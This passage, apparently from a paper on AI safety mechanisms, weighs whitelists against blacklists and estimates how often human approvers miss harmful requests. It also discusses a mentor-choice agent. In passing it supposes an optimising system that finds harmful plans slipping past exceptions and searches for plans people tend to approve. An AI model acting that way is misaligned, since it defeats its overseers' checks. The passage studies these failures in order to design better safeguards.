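| Harm bound | Actions that a plausible theory considers dangerous | Raise α or the accepted risk | Actions that only a less probable theory recognises as dangerous |
| Side-effect penalty | Large changes in what the system can do | Lower λ | Damage that earns more than it costs |

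Suppose operators add 20 exceptions to a whitelist, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of containing no harmful plan. The chance that all 20 are safe is only 36 percent, and a strong search will probably find any harmful plan that scores well. The whitelist is still better than a blacklist with the same error rate, because a mistaken exception allows only the plans it covers, while a blacklist allows every plan its designers didn't think of.

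Operators can avoid permanent exceptions by having the system ask each time, but people also make mistakes when approving individual requests. If a system asks 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who catches 95 percent of the harmful ones will still approve about one a year. The number will be higher if the system searches for plans that people tend to approve.

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids part of this problem because the mentor chooses the action instead of judging the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the person would never carry it out. Letting the mentor choose is safer than asking for approval, but whenever the agent does so, it can do no more than its mentor can.
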